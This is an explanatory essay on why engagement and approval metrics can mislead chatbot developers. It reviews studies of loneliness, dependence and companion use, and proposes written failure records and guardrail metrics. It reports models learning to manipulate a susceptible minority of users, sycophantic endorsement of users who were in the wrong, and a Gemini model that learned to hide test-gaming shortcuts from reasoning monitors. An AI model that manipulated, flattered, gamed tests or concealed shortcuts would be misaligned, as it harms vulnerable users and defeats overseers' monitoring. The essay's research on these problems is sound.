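All of these users were simulated, and the researchers designed them to reward bad behaviour. The booking tool never worked, and users who took a risky step were always pleased at first. Williams and colleagues say they were testing whether manipulation could emerge in plausible conditions, not how often it does. They found the same pattern in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it wasn't limited to one small model. All of these models are now old, however.

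Simulation is popular because it is cheap, and El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, describe growing support for training models on simulated users. The PRISM-X experiment suggests that simulated users may miss individual preferences. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each participant, talk to the four models and rank them. Overall, GPT-4o put the models in the same order as people did and rewarded sycophancy about as much. But it picked the participant's own favourite only 32% of the time, against 25% by chance. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time.

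Simulated users may therefore predict average preferences fairly well but individual preferences poorly. This is a concern for the 2% result, which depends on differences between people. In the simulation, susceptible users could be identified by a reliable clue and consistently rewarded harm. Real susceptible users might be harder to identify, and some would be angry with the chatbot a week later.

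Real feedback is also scarce. If one reply in a thousand gets a heart and 2% of hearts come from susceptible users, a million replies contain only 20 examples from those users. This would slow a small company down, but it is less reassuring for a large one. The Meta team's training set had about 100,000 hearts, and 2% of that is 2,000. The experiment doesn't show how many people would reward a chatbot for encouraging their worst habits, but it gives good reason to doubt that a small number would be harmless.

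### A penalty that taught silence

Williams and colleagues also asked one of their therapy models to write out its reasoning before it replied. They had never trained it on written reasoning, but it nearly always justified its harmful advice as for the user's own good. Developers read such reasoning to catch misbehaviour, which gives them a motive to penalise reasoning that looks bad.

In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a case in which Google accidentally applied a penalty to a model's written reasoning. The penalty was meant to stop the model from taking shortcuts, such as gaming a test instead of solving the problem. The model could avoid it by giving up the shortcut or by no longer mentioning it, but only the second option let it keep the reward from the shortcut.

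Over the run, language about such shortcuts became 61% less common. Judged by that measure alone, the model would have seemed to be working more honestly. But the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), adds that signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves became 26% more common. If the shortcuts grew at the same rate, then for every 100 at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned.

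The run was small, and no part of it went into a product. For comparison, Google had a similar run in which the penalty couldn't depend on the reasoning, and that model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. The penalty is therefore the likely reason the first model stopped mentioning them. Google could see what had happened because it examined the solutions as well as the reasoning, and it cites the case as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

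## Whether the answers and habits users like are good for them

A model trained on approval or engagement learns to give people what they like or return to. This is a fault only if some of those things are bad for them. Researchers have looked for such harm by following heavy chatbot users, and by comparing people given an agreeable chatbot with people given a critical one.

### The case for trusting users

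In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI defends counting return visits. It rejects clicks and time spent as measures of success, and says that spending less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that it worked. But it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, arguing that they come back because ChatGPT is useful. Its spokesperson gave The New York Times the same reason. OpenAI adds that its goals match its users', since people whom ChatGPT genuinely helps will want to keep subscribing.

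A broader defence is that adults can usually judge for themselves. Novelists aren't expected to prove that finishing their books makes readers better off. A company that overrides its customers' choices for their own good may only be imposing its staff's tastes. Han and colleagues made the same complaint about expert annotators. Many people also get real help. The Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian think tank, cites studies in which an AI companion eased loneliness about as much as contact with another person.

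These are good reasons to take return visits seriously, but even if helpful answers bring people back, those who return weren't necessarily helped. Suppose a chatbot serves 800 of its 1,000 users well and 200 badly. If 60% of the well-served users return and 20% of the others do, 480 of the 520 returning users (92%) were well served, so a return is good evidence of help. Then an update makes the chatbot more habit-forming for the badly served users, and 80% of them return. The number of returning users rises by 23% to 640, although the chatbot serves nobody any better, and the share of returning users who were well served falls to 75%.

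OpenAI accepts part of this. In the same post, it says that since the GPT-4o update it has been trying to measure how useful ChatGPT is over longer periods, as well as whether people like an answer when they read it.

### A month with ChatGPT

In a trial run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, 981 people used ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day over four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, to a neutral, professional voice or to a more expressive, "engaging" voice. They also randomly assigned the type of conversation. Some people got a personal question each day, such as what they were most grateful for, some got a practical or factual one, and some chose their own topics.

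Participants filled in questionnaires on four outcomes: loneliness, how much they socialised with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot (including distress at being without it), and "problematic use", meaning excessive or compulsive use that harms the rest of a person's life.

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, so later differences between them probably come from the chatbot. People given the engaging voice used it for an average of 6.16 minutes a day, 42% longer than the 4.35 minutes for those given text. But the current version of the paper reports no significant effect of chatbot type or conversation type on any of the four outcomes. The design choice therefore raised an engagement metric considerably with no detectable benefit or harm. The extra time was less than two minutes a day, though, and speaking may simply take longer than typing, so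 a larger change might have had an effect.

The March 2025 version reported that voice users ended up less lonely and less dependent than text users. Those estimates compared people who spent equal time with the chatbot, which undoes part of the random assignment. Because the voices led people to talk longer, someone who typed for six minutes a day was probably keener on the chatbot than someone who spoke for six. A difference in loneliness or dependence between them could come from their keenness rather than from the voice.

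### Heavy use, loneliness and dependence

The researchers set a minimum amount of use, but participants decided how far to exceed it. Those who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, socialised less and had higher scores for dependence and problematic use, after the researchers adjusted for their earlier scores. Time spent was most strongly linked to dependence, with a regression coefficient of 0.10 on a scale of 1 to 5, compared with 0.03 on a scale of 1 to 4 for loneliness.

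These correlations can't show that heavy use makes people lonely. If someone's partner leaves in the second week, that person may become lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more. Controlling for loneliness at the start doesn't solve this, because the breakup came later. The chatbot might even have made that month easier. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes. To learn what heavy use does, researchers could randomly assign some heavy users a daily limit and compare them with the rest.

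The correlations still undermine the claim that engagement is a good proxy. A proxy has to rise and fall with the thing it represents, even if it doesn't cause it. In this trial, the people who used the chatbot most were doing worse on average, yet a company that judged success by minutes of use would have counted them among its most satisfied customers.

The trial in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) provides little evidence about extreme use, since even the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day. Only 39% of the 2,539 people recruited finished the trial, and those who reacted most strongly may have dropped out.

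In November 2024, Phang and colleagues also surveyed 4,076 people who used ChatGPT's voice mode of their own accord. Of these, 1,743 were "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. Both power users and other respondents said that ChatGPT helped them cope with difficult situations. Power users were slightly more likely to call it a friend and to get upset if its voice or personality changed, but only a minority of either group considered it a friend. These respondents may not be typical, because users chose whether to answer and the survey appeared only on the website, although voice mode had started on phones.

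Phang and colleagues then used automated classifiers to search the power users' conversations for signs of emotion, such as seeking support or expressing affection. Among roughly 6,000 of these users, most showed any given sign rarely or never. The signs appeared regularly in the top tenth, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. Most people's habits changed little over the three months, but a small group became more emotional with the chatbot and another small group became less so. The researchers couldn't tell whether the chatbot or events in people's lives had caused these changes, but they did find that people who use the chatbot equally heavily can use it in very different ways.

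### Agreeable advice about quarrels

Experiments on agreeable answers give clearer evidence about cause, because the researchers decide how the chatbot behaves. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 leading models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do, and found that on average the models did so 49% more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only posts where other members had decided that the poster was in the wrong. The models endorsed the poster's behaviour in 51% of these cases.

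They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In one, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma taken from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In another, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that either took their side or disapproved. The table gives the effect of the agreeable version compared with the critical one, in points on seven-point scales.

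| Participants' ratings | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| I was in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| I would apologise or try to put things right | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| The response was good | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| The AI is capable | +0.47 | +0.43 |
| The AI has integrity | +0.61 | +0.45 |
| I would come back with similar questions | +0.83 | +0.61 |

Making the replies more agreeable raised everything a company would be likely to track, but it also made people less willing to repair a relationship. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had seen critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had seen agreeable ones.

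Whether this is harmful depends on who was right. In the imagined dilemmas, the forum's members had agreed that the person was wrong, though other people might disagree. In the real conflicts, nobody knew who was right, and some participants may have been right to stand firm. People also reported only what they intended to do. Someone who feels vindicated may still apologise later, and someone who says they would return to a chatbot may not.

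The experiments also had no neutral chatbot, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people more conciliatory. Cheng and colleagues explain that they left one out because people often took neutral replies as approval. But the agreeable chatbot in the live conversations endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do, so those conversations roughly compare what people already use with a franker alternative, which is the choice a developer faces.

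These results weaken the argument that adults can judge advice for themselves, because judging requires knowing what kind of advice one is getting. According to Stanford University (2026), participants rated the agreeable and critical chatbots as equally objective. In the third experiment, all participants read AI-written replies, but the researchers told some of them that a person had written the replies. Participants trusted the replies less when they believed an AI had written them, but the agreeable replies affected their judgement just as much. A friendly or machine-like tone made no significant difference to this effect.

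The argument also applies only to the person who chose the chatbot. The friend or relative who doesn't get an apology made no such choice and doesn't rate the answers.

PsyPost describes three further experiments, in which people discussed political issues with flattering or disagreeing chatbots. Flattery increased people's belief that they were better than average. The first two experiments also included a chatbot with no special instructions, the kind of comparison that Cheng and colleagues lacked.

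Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree* cites a survey whose respondents wanted AI to challenge and correct them more. They may sincerely want this and still rate an agreeable reply higher after an argument with their sister, much like the party guests in Kleinberg and colleagues' example, who keep eating crisps they wish the host would take away. A company that looks only at ratings would not learn that users also want to be challenged.

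### People who use chatbots for company

Many people use general chatbots such as ChatGPT mainly for tasks. On Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters, some come for companionship and want the conversation itself. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), an early version of research by Yutong Zhang, Dora Zhao and colleagues, draws on a survey of 1,131 Character.AI users, 244 of whom also donated their chats, totalling more than 413,000 messages. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the final version as *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026).

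According to Stanford University's summary of the findings from August 2026, people who used the chatbots intensely and felt proud of it, or found it meaningful, reported good well-being. Among people with small social networks, however, intense use was associated with poor well-being, most strongly for those who came mainly for companionship. A metric based on messages sent would score both groups as equally successful.

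People who were more willing to tell the chatbot sensitive things about themselves also tended to report lower well-being. This surprised the researchers, because opening up to another person is usually associated with higher well-being. Zhang and Zhao suspect this is partly because a chatbot can't share anything about itself in return, as a friend would.

That is plausible, but people in distress also have more painful things to disclose, and may tell a chatbot because they have nobody else to tell. The survey can't separate these explanations, just as the ChatGPT trial couldn't explain heavy use. The chat records are also limited, because only about a fifth of the respondents donated them, and people with the most private conversations were probably the least willing. The survey also asked everyone to pick one main use from a list that included productivity, entertainment and social connection,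 so someone who started for fun and stayed for company could report only one of those uses.

Whether loneliness causes long conversations or results from them matters more when a company tries to lengthen conversations than when it only measures them. If lonely people simply talk more, long conversations are a poor sign of well-being, but prolonging them might do no damage. If long conversations keep lonely people away from others, a chatbot trained to prolong them would make its users worse off. Neither case supports treating longer conversations as better.

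### Rare harms and large averages

*Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.07% of active users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, about 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and about 0.15% have conversations that explicitly indicate possible suicidal planning or intent. Some users belong to more than one group, so the percentages can't be added together.

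These small shares amount to hundreds of thousands of users a week, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. Phang and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at over 400 million in early 2025. At 400 million, 0.07% is 280,000 people and 0.15% is 600,000.

The estimates are uncertain because it is hard to detect anything so rare. Suppose that 500 of a million users are in crisis. A detector that finds 80% of them and wrongly flags only 0.03% of everyone else will flag 400 people correctly and about 300 by mistake. The estimated rate will be 0.07% when the true rate is 0.05%, and the detector will have missed 100 people in crisis. OpenAI says that it has to tolerate some false alarms to catch enough real cases, and that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

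The estimates also don't show how much of the trouble ChatGPT caused. Some people develop psychosis without ever using a chatbot, and a person may turn to ChatGPT because they are already in crisis. Measuring ChatGPT's effect would require a comparison with similar people who don't use it. The estimates also cover only a single week, so if different people are affected each week, the share over a year would be higher.

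Even a perfect measure of well-being could hide harm to a group this small if the company looked only at the average. Suppose an update improves life by 0.1 points on a ten-point scale for 99.85% of users and worsens it by 5 points for the other 0.15%. The average still rises by about 0.09 points, so the company would probably release the update. An approval signal has the same weakness. Williams and colleagues' experiments showed that a model can learn to treat a susceptible minority differently while giving everyone else good advice.

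Ordinary trials are too small to study the few users who become heavily attached. If 0.15% of people do, a trial of 981 would include only one or two of them, and researchers would need about 67,000 participants to expect 100. The lack of significant effects in the ChatGPT trial is therefore mildly reassuring about typical users, but we learn almost nothing from it about the people OpenAI's estimates describe.

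User preferences can also fail to reflect the value of protecting these people. OpenAI tested safety summaries, which help ChatGPT recognise a risk that builds up over time, and found that in everyday chats users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without them. This suggests that the summaries don't annoy users, but an A/B test that counts approval would give no reason to keep them, even though they might save someone's life.

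OpenAI now includes emotional reliance in its standard safety tests. It estimates that an update to GPT-5 reduced unsuitable replies in conversations involving such reliance by about 80%. This figure covers only ChatGPT's replies, and users might remain just as attached after getting better ones. The replies are also hard to judge, since clinicians who rated responses to sensitive conversations agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

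### Where use and benefit go together

Engagement is most believable as a proxy on tasks like those people bring to a search engine, where they can soon tell whether they got what they needed. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula can try it at once, and if it works, they have a good reason to come back with the next problem. People's ratings are also informative, since the PRISM-X participants rewarded concrete, tailored answers more than flattery.

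Users' approval is a weaker sign that an answer is good for them when they can't check it. OpenAI gives the example of a user who wants help understanding laboratory results. A clear explanation may help that person ask their doctor better questions, but they would probably give the same thumbs-up to one that was clear but wrong. Users can only partly check advice on preparing for a hard conversation with a manager. They will find out how the conversation went, but if it went badly, they may blame the manager rather than the advice.

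Companionship and emotional support can also benefit users, as the studies of loneliness suggest. A lonely person who feels better after an evening's conversation and returns the next day may be getting what they need, or may be putting off a phone call to a friend. A company can't tell which from the return visit alone, and would have to ask about the person's contact with friends, or at least about the rest of their week.

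Using a chatbot more can benefit people, but only up to a point. A student who asks for more practice questions will probably learn more, until the chatbot starts doing the homework. This limit is harder to detect with general-purpose chatbots because the same person may use one in a single day for help with a spreadsheet, help with a quarrel, and company. A count of daily users records that person once, whether or not each use was beneficial.

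## Naming the failure before adopting the metric

A company may still decide to count daily users because it needs some number to compare versions of its chatbot. Before adopting the count, its developers can write down how they expect it to go wrong and what would make them stop using it. One page is enough. It should state the construct, the decision the metric will inform, the gaming behaviour in one sentence, and the people it would hurt. It should also name a companion measure that worsens when gaming raises the metric, an audit measure (as NAEP was for the state tests), and the result that would lead the developers to drop the metric.

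### A record for next-day return

The table shows an example of such a record for the share of users who return the next day. The thresholds are invented, and a real company would set them from its own data.

| Entry | Share of users who return the next day |
|---|---|
| Construct | Helpfulness: users finish or understand something they would have found harder alone, and are no worse off for using the chatbot |
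| Decision | Choosing between two versions after a four-week A/B test. Nobody may use the metric as a reward signal in training |
| Gaming behaviour | The chatbot will leave tasks slightly unfinished and make people feel guilty for leaving, so that they come back the next day |
| Who would be hurt | Lonely or distressed users, who are probably the easiest to draw back; friends and relatives who see less of them; anyone who needed the task finished today |
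| Companion measure | The share of users who report, in a short survey sent the next day, that the chatbot left work undone or made them feel bad about leaving |
| Audit measure | Every three months, outside researchers ask a random sample from each version, including people who have stopped using it, whether the help worked and how much they saw of other people. Nobody judges the product team by the answers |
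| Result that would retire it | Returns rise in two tests running while the audit measure stays flat or falls, or reviewers find the named behaviour in more than 1 in 200 sampled conversations |

The first entry makes the company state how far its claim goes beyond what it measures. Salaudeen and colleagues ask evaluators to state whether a claim is about something they can observe directly, such as return visits, or about a construct, such as helpfulness. The second entry stops people from treating evidence about one use of the metric as evidence about another.

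The people hurt may not be users. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp give the example of navigation apps that minimised each driver's journey time. The apps sent traffic down local roads, which increased the average journey time and put many more cars on residential streets. Residents had no way to register this in the apps' figures, and it took years for anyone to address the problem.

A companion measure can show where a gain came from. Suppose 400 of 1,000 users return under the old version and 420 under the new one, while the number who report unfinished work in a survey rises from 100 to 130. If the 30 extra people all come back, and only 10 of them would have done so otherwise, they account for the whole gain of 20. But people who have become attached to the chatbot may be the least likely to complain about it in a survey, so the record also requires reviewers to read conversations.

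The last entry matters because metrics stop being useful. Partnership on AI's *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics* warns that this may happen quickly, since targets encourage gaming and circumstances change. It criticises Facebook for never publishing an evaluation of whether "meaningful social interactions" improved anyone's well-being. Facebook did report that a related change to its video product cut time on the site by about 5%, or 50 million hours a day, but spending less time there doesn't mean the time was better spent. In Facebook's own 2018 surveys, many users said their feeds had got worse. Staff would have had a stronger case for dropping the metric if they had agreed beforehand that such a result would retire it.

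### Paired measures and guardrails

Managers have long used companion measures under other names. Andrew Grove, who ran the chipmaker Intel, noticed that people who start measuring their stock of parts carefully tend to reduce it, which is good until they run out of something. He suggested also counting shortages, so that "both effect and counter-effect are measured," as quoted in *'High Output Management' by Andrew S. Grove* (2016). A longer extract in *LEADERSHIP LIBRARY* adds that managers who measure the quantity of work should also measure its quality. Grove's advice comes from experience, and he offers no test of it.

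Companies that run many A/B tests use guardrail metrics, which must not get worse while a team tries to improve something else. Kohavi and colleagues distinguish between guardrails that protect the business and guardrails that check the experiment itself, for instance by confirming that the groups are the intended sizes.

PostHog's *Guardrail metrics for A/B tests, explained* describes an Airbnb test that hid the house rules at checkout to increase bookings. Bookings rose, but guests' review ratings fell. The company could see the drop because ratings were one of the test's guardrails.

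InfoQ's *Airbnb* (2021) describes the company's rules for testing changes. If a metric falls by more than a set amount, the affected teams review the change. For especially sensitive metrics such as revenue, any statistically significant fall, however small, triggers a review. Tests must also run long enough to give a precise estimate, since a short test might miss a fall.

Companies usually apply the same guardrails to many tests to catch general damage, whereas they would choose the companion measure in the record to catch one predicted behaviour. Spotify's *What is a Guardrail Metric?* lists common guardrails such as crashes, loading times, revenue, complaints to customer support and use of other parts of the product. None of these is likely to detect flattery.

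Some guardrails could even protect the gaming behaviour. According to Rydberg (2026), in *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point*, Spotify requires every test to monitor "core engagement". This makes sense for a music app, where a sudden drop in listening probably means something has broken. But a chatbot company with the same rule would get a warning whenever an update made its chatbot do less to keep users talking. The GPT-4o version that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 would have passed, because users returned to it more often.

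Each guardrail metric a company adds to an A/B test also makes it harder to control the risk of a wrong decision. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) sets out a formal rule for combining the metrics, under which a significant decline in any of them counts against releasing the new version.

Suppose a company releases a version only if a test shows that it does no serious damage on any of five guardrails. If a harmless version has an 80% chance of passing each guardrail, and the guardrails are independent, it passes all five only 0.8⁵ = 33% of the time. Raising each chance to 96% raises the overall chance to about 82%, but this requires about 86% more users if the test keeps the usual 5% limit on wrongly clearing a harmful version on each guardrail. This is a good reason to choose one companion measure carefully rather than add every possible one.

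### Imagining that it has already failed

The sentence naming the gaming behaviour resembles the result of a pre-mortem, a planning exercise that the psychologist Gary Klein popularised. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) explains that people in a pre-mortem assume the project has failed and say what did go wrong, whereas at an ordinary review they say what might. A chatbot team might imagine a newspaper investigation published a year after it adopted next-day return as its metric, then write the article's opening paragraph.

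Klein argues that a pre-mortem makes it safe for knowledgeable people to voice doubts. He also cites a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, which he says found that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for outcomes. *The premortem* calls the academic literature "thin" and points out that this is the only study Klein's article cites. Even if the finding is right, it is about how people explain events and doesn't show that teams holding pre-mortems make better decisions.

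Public health researchers have a similar practice. Planners of a health programme often draw a logic model, a diagram of the steps through which it should help people. In 2015 Chris Bonell and colleagues proposed that planners also draw a "dark logic model" of how the programme could harm people, using social theory, experience of similar programmes and the knowledge of local people.

The chain of harm from maximising next-day return might begin when developers favour a version that ends conversations on a cliffhanger. A lonely user starts checking in every evening, then turns down invitations so they can keep doing it, and after some months has fewer friends to call. Describing these steps is much more useful than a bare warning about "dependence", because the company can measure something at each step and look for the early ones before anyone reaches the last.

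Other writers recommend using several metrics rather than one. Rachel Thomas and David Uminsky, in *Reliance on Metrics Is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (2022), suggest combining them with qualitative accounts and involving the people affected. In *AI Wellbeing Dashboard*, amandango proposes that people rate each interaction with a chatbot on how it made them feel, whether it left them more able to make their own choices, and whether they achieved what they wanted. A public ranking of AI products would then give companies a reason to improve.

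The question about making one's own choices improves on a thumbs-up. But the same person answers every question just after the conversation, when someone who has received flattering advice is likely to feel good about all of it. amandango accepts that following people for years would be better but defends the short survey as easier to run. That is a fair reason to use the survey for measurement, but a public ranking would make its score a target to optimise.

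Buijsman and Veluwenkamp raise a different problem. Metrics can conflict, and a long list of them provides no way to choose between them. In lending, for instance, it is nearly always impossible to satisfy all the common definitions of fairness at once, so somebody has to decide which matters most and defend the choice.

Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, treat such conflicts as an advantage, arguing that training on several conflicting metrics together makes it harder for a model to exploit the quirks of any one of them. The earlier formula for a score, S = aV + cX, shows when this should work. Suppose one metric is V + 0.5X, where V is the value of a reply and X is flattery, and another is V − 0.5X. Their sum is 2V, so flattery no longer raises the score. If both metrics are V + 0.5X, their sum is 2V + X, and flattery counts for as much relative to value as before. Combining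 a thumbs-up rate with votes between two answers is close to the second case, because both record what people like on reading a reply.

### Trying to break the metric

Once developers have named a behaviour, they can write a crude rule for choosing replies that produces only that behaviour, and see how it scores. To test a model that predicts thumbs-up, for example, they could answer every prompt with "What a brilliant question! You're clearly on the right track." If this scores nearly as well as a good chatbot, they should reject the metric as a target. The test takes perhaps an afternoon and involves no users.

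Published benchmarks have failed tests of this kind, including the one on which agents could pass airline-booking tasks by doing nothing. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Xiaosen Zheng, Tianyu Pang and colleagues submitted the same fixed text in answer to every question on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges which of two answers is better. This text had a win rate of 86.5% after the benchmark's correction for length. The researchers had carefully designed it to confuse the judge, so an ordinary model wouldn't produce it by chance. But training searches for whatever scores well, so it is dangerous to train a model on rewards from a judge that rates a fixed text above real answers.

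A good score for the crude policy is much stronger evidence that the metric is flawed than a bad score is that the metric is safe. Users might dislike a chatbot that only flatters them but still reward a useful one that flatters a little. Suppose 70% of users approve of a good reply, 30% approve of pure flattery, and 74% approve of the good reply with a compliment added. The metric appears safe because the crude policy scores badly, yet training on it would favour adding the compliment. Developers should therefore also test whether adding the named behaviour to good replies raises the score.

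Next-day return is harder to test because it needs real people, and nobody should make lonely users feel guilty to find out whether guilt brings them back. A company could try a mild version, such as ending each conversation with the promise of another tip tomorrow, on adults who have agreed to take part. Simulated users would avoid the ethical problem, but they predict individual people's reactions poorly.

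A separate critic can look for faults that the metric's designers have missed. Gupta, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Litmus*, describe a system that the accounting firm PwC uses on client projects. It reads the source code of an AI product, asks its developers questions and proposes metrics for each part. A language model then attacks the proposals on four points:

- whether the part of the product can influence what the metric measures;
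- when the number means anything;
- whether the necessary data exist;
- whether a higher number is really better.

If a research assistant replies that it has insufficient evidence, the developers may regard this as proper caution or as a failure. Their view determines whether they should welcome a rise in such replies or worry about it.

Litmus drafted 77 metrics for a system that answers scientific questions. The critic reviewed 57, passing 36, flagging 10 and rejecting 11. For example, it rejected a measure of search accuracy because the designers had attached it to a component that only extracts text from PDFs. Removing the 11 rejected metrics cut overlap by about a third, and the rest still covered all six failures on the researchers' list.

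The critic is good at catching metrics that make no sense, but it is never instructed to consider what behaviour would maximise them. Next-day return might well pass, since the data exist and the company is sure that higher is better. It would be simple to add a question about the easiest way to raise the number without helping anyone. Litmus also uses similar models to design and criticise metrics, so both may miss the same problems. A person from outside the product team would be a useful second critic.

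Litmus's metrics agreed with separate quality labels better than the metrics from four rival set-ups did on all three products tested, but the lead was clear only on the scientific questions. Gupta and colleagues state that using Litmus on real projects doesn't show that it beats designing metrics by hand, and they leave that comparison to a future study.

### Watching for the behaviour after adoption

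Naming a behaviour also tells people what to look for once a product is in use. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analyses 137,154 posts made to a Reddit forum about ChatGPT between December 2022 and November 2025. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy and posts about feeling attached to it began to rise soon after GPT-4o came out in May 2024.

The researchers then asked how early someone could have noticed. Their monitoring method sorts posts into categories and tests every day whether a chosen category has grown by more than 5% over its past level. Ordinary statistical tests, repeated daily for long enough, would eventually raise a false alarm, so the method uses tests designed to keep the chance of any false alarm below 10% however long the monitoring lasts.

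When run on the old posts in chronological order, the monitor raised its first alert about therapy on 29 October 2024, almost six months before OpenAI released the update it later withdrew. Therapy was already a recognisable category in posts from the first 16 weeks after ChatGPT's launch, so a company could have chosen to monitor it from the start.

But the researchers chose to test therapy after learning that it mattered. Posts expressing gratitude to ChatGPT would have triggered an alert at about the same time, and probably no one would have thought gratitude worth monitoring. The alert also depended on good categories. When the researchers used only categories the method had learned from the first 16 weeks, it never raised an alert about therapy, probably because later therapy posts were too different. A company that named a behaviour once and never revised its description could miss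 it in the same way.

A rise in such posts isn't evidence of harm either. A fifth of the posts about therapy alone described a positive effect on the writer's life. Reddit posters are also younger, more often male and better educated than the general public, and they write about what seems worth posting rather than everything they do. An alert is a reason to check the audit measure, which can show whether people are better or worse off.

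The forum showed that a rare use can matter enormously to the people who depend on it, which could not be seen in usage figures. OpenAI's figures suggest that only about 2% of ChatGPT messages concern companionship or similar social and emotional matters. But in the week after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, at least 30% of the complaints on the forum involved emotional support or attachment.

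### What developers and lawmakers have committed to

OpenAI made its most specific promises in May 2025, after withdrawing the GPT-4o update. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and block launches "based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned an optional early test phase for users who want to give feedback, and promised to list known limitations when it announces an update.

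OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests, but its promise to block launches is harder to check. It didn't promise to publish the cases in which it holds a model back, so outsiders mostly see the models that pass. It also didn't promise to write down what behaviour each new reward might teach before using it. That step might have helped most in April.

Anthropic also writes, in its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, that it wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, someone we return to because they add something to our lives and not because we feel compelled to. This comes close to naming the failure, but it describes how Claude should behave and does not specify which metrics the company uses to choose between versions of it.

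As introduced in 2025, California's SB 243 would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or encouraging them to use the product more. Legislators removed this requirement before the governor signed the bill that October. The final law requires measures such as a procedure for responding to suicidal users and reminders for children to take a break. New York's 2025 law on AI companions also requires crisis procedures, along with regular reminders that the user isn't talking to a person.

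Neither law limits the metrics that a company may use to train or choose its models. Even the clause that California dropped covered only how the chatbot treats users. A company could have obeyed it by filtering out the most obvious tricks while still training on return visits, and training with such filters has led models to manipulate people in less obvious ways.

### What a written record can't prevent

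The most obvious objection is that people can't name a failure they can't imagine. Nobody at Meta seems to have expected that training on hearts would produce a chatbot that kept saying goodbye. The audit measure is the most expensive entry in a record, but also the most valuable, because it is the only one that helps with unforeseen failures. It can show that users aren't benefiting even if nobody knows why.

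A completed form can also create false confidence. The team may name a mild failure, choose a companion measure that is sure to look fine, and treat the metric as approved. Salaudeen and colleagues stress that no single checklist can settle questions of validity, which need repeated work. It would help to have someone outside the team write the sentence about gaming, and to reopen the record whenever the company changes how it uses the metric.

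Companion measures can also be gamed. If developers reward a low rate of reported unfinished tasks, the chatbot may learn to announce that everything is finished. Keeping the companion measure out of training delays this but doesn't rule it out, because developers who repeatedly choose versions that do well on it are still selecting for it. They should name the gaming behaviour for the companion measure too. This could go on forever, so at some point the company has to rely on an audit measure that it doesn't use to choose versions.

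The effort required is a weaker objection to the written part. Gupta and colleagues cite a survey of 110 papers on text-generation systems, which gave no reason for about 77% of their uses of a metric. Writing a sentence about each use would have taken minutes. Surveying people who have stopped using a product takes much longer, and a small company may be able to do this only for the metrics it trains on or uses to approve launches.

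### Whether naming a failure changes decisions

There is almost no direct evidence that naming the failure before adopting a metric changes decisions. The nearest evidence comes from guardrails, which also require a company to decide in advance what would worry it. InfoQ reports that Airbnb's system flagged about 25 experiments a month and that the company stopped about five of them after review, so preset checks seem to change some decisions. But PostHog reports that Airbnb ran thousands of experiments a month, so the company stopped very few, and neither account shows what would have happened to those five without the system.

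Spotify's figure is more striking and harder to interpret. Rydberg writes that the company rolls back 42% of its experiments after guardrails detect damage. According to Spotify, though, the 42% also includes experiments in which the main metric didn't improve. Spotify might have dropped many of those changes anyway. Both pages also advertise Spotify's testing software.

Rydberg gives a good reason for setting guardrails before a test. People who wait for the results before deciding what counts as damage will explain any damage away. That is plausible, and a company could test it by requiring a written record for a random half of its proposed metrics, then comparing how many it adopted from each half and how many later failed an audit.

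The GPT-4o update shows the limits of naming a failure. If the employees' account is right, OpenAI's staff had named the fault before launch, but nobody had agreed that finding it would stop the launch. The record lacked that agreement, which should have been its last entry, and nobody had the authority to enforce one.

Commercial pressure makes that entry hard to enforce. *AgentX* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents propose and test changes to a commercial recommender. A change that severely damages a guardrail is blocked, but one that does moderate damage goes to human reviewers, who can approve it if the gain is large enough. This is sensible when the gain is real, but when the metric can be gamed, a very large gain may be the clearest sign of gaming. Reviewers should therefore look harder for the named behaviour as the gain grows.

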